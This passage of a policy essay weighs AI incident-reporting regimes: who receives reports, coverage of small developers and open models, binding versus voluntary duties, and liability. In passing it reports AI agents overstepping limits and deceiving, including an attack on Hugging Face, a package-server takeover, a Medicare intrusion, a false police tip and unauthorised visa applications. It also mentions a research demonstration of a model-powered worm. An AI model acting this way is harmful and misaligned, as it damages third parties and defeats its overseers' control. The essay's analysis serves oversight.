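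Arnold and Llerena also argue that state regulators often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They want states to pass important findings to federal officials, and note that EU law allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Sharing would help whichever body received the report. It would also reduce the burden of having several regulators, because a developer could notify one and leave officials to inform the others.

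Sending all first notices to one recipient would solve most of the Medicare problem without taking anything away from sector regulators. Giving one body the exclusive power to stop a model, as Anthropic's draft would, is harder to justify. If the Commerce Department misjudged a danger or was reluctant to go to court, no other federal agency could suspend the model.

### Large developers, open models and ordinary agents

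Most of these proposals cover only the largest developers. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the basis for its draft, covers a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Supporters of such limits argue that these companies have the most capable models and can afford to comply.

Smaller companies may find OpenAI's proposed monitoring rules harder to meet. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the rules could become a "moat" against competitors if they eventually applied to more companies. He accepts that the protections may be necessary anyway. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and had delayed its research. In 2025 it had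 warned Newsom that young companies often could not absorb such costs.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, would judge an agent by its autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, rather than by the size of its model. The computing power used to train a model does not show what an agent built on it is allowed to do. A small model with access to a company's bank account could do more harm than a much larger one that only answers questions. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and many could browse the web or control a computer.

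Open-weight models create a separate problem because their developers may never learn what a model does once somebody has downloaded it. A reporting duty on the developer alone would then produce no report. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to every company in the chain that supplies and uses a model. They cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in an experiment that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads from one computer to another) and adapt its strategy as it spread.

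The worm is a better argument for monitoring open models than for this kind of reporting. Somebody would normally have to release it, which would be misuse, and that person is unlikely to report it. The argument about ordinary agents is stronger, because a business that sees its agent make unauthorised payments could report them even if the model's developer never finds out.

All four test cases involved OpenAI or Anthropic, so rules limited to large developers could have covered them. The cases are weak evidence about what happens elsewhere, because these two companies search their own systems and publish some of what they find. A sensible extension would keep the heaviest duties for the largest developers and ask businesses that use agents to file a short report when an agent causes serious harm. Matias and Zhang add that reporting would be more reliable if filing took little effort and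 there were agreed standards for describing incidents, neither of which is true yet.

### Binding and voluntary duties

President Trump has described calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". He relies mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders meant to sustain a boom that industry leaders say drives the economy. Technology groups also say that differing state laws burden companies. The strongest practical argument for a voluntary scheme is speed, since federal agencies published detailed practices for control incidents within three months of the July attack, while Congress has passed nothing.

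Newsom replies that leaving regulation to the companies allows "the fox to guard the henhouse". On reporting, the record at least partly supports him. OpenAI's late notice to Australia shows what can happen when a developer chooses the timing, although Anthropic told the government about its unwanted visa applications without waiting for a law.

Some companies that would bear the duties are now asking for them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. He expects an opportunity when the new Congress arrives in 2027. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now calling for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

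A binding duty would also help developers that already search their logs and publish what they find, because they now face bad press and lawsuits that developers that say nothing may avoid. Voluntary practices can still be useful for technical details, such as how to preserve evidence, because agencies can update them much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

### Whether "rogue AI" excuses negligence

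A broader objection to regulating failures that start inside AI systems is that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from ordinary carelessness by the people who ran them. A Bloomberg editorial, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives as *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, concludes that there were "human failures all around", pointing out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards, supplied the agents' tools and failed to restrain the behaviour it had prompted.

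The lawyers for the California Attorney General make the argument most forcefully. In their complaint, they call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and contrast this with "science fiction fantasies" of AI systems run amok. They allege that OpenAI knew its models could take deceptive and destructive actions and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If so, the law needs no new category, because a company that exposes others to a foreseeable danger should be liable for it, whether the danger comes from a car, a toy or an AI agent.

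Much of this is convincing. The alert of 27 June and the resumption of tests on 7 July were human decisions, and OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An agent cannot be fined or sued, and a company that could avoid responsibility by calling its model uncontrollable would have less reason to control it.

Classifying a failure by its origin helps investigators decide where to look, but it does not excuse the people who allowed the failure. A court can still find the developer negligent.

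Liability also has limits that reporting could help overcome. A lawsuit usually needs a victim who knows about the injury and who caused it, and for a week Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. Few people would sue over the Medicare intrusion or the false police tip, because neither caused much measurable loss. The package-server takeover had no outside victim, yet it was the event from which a regulator could have learned the most before July.

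California's suit could do more than compensate people for past harm, since the state is asking the court to order safer testing. But litigation can be slow, and Bonta did not sue until four months after the attack. The Bloomberg editorial asks Congress to consider confidential reporting of serious agent incidents and outside audits, as well as clearer rules on who pays.
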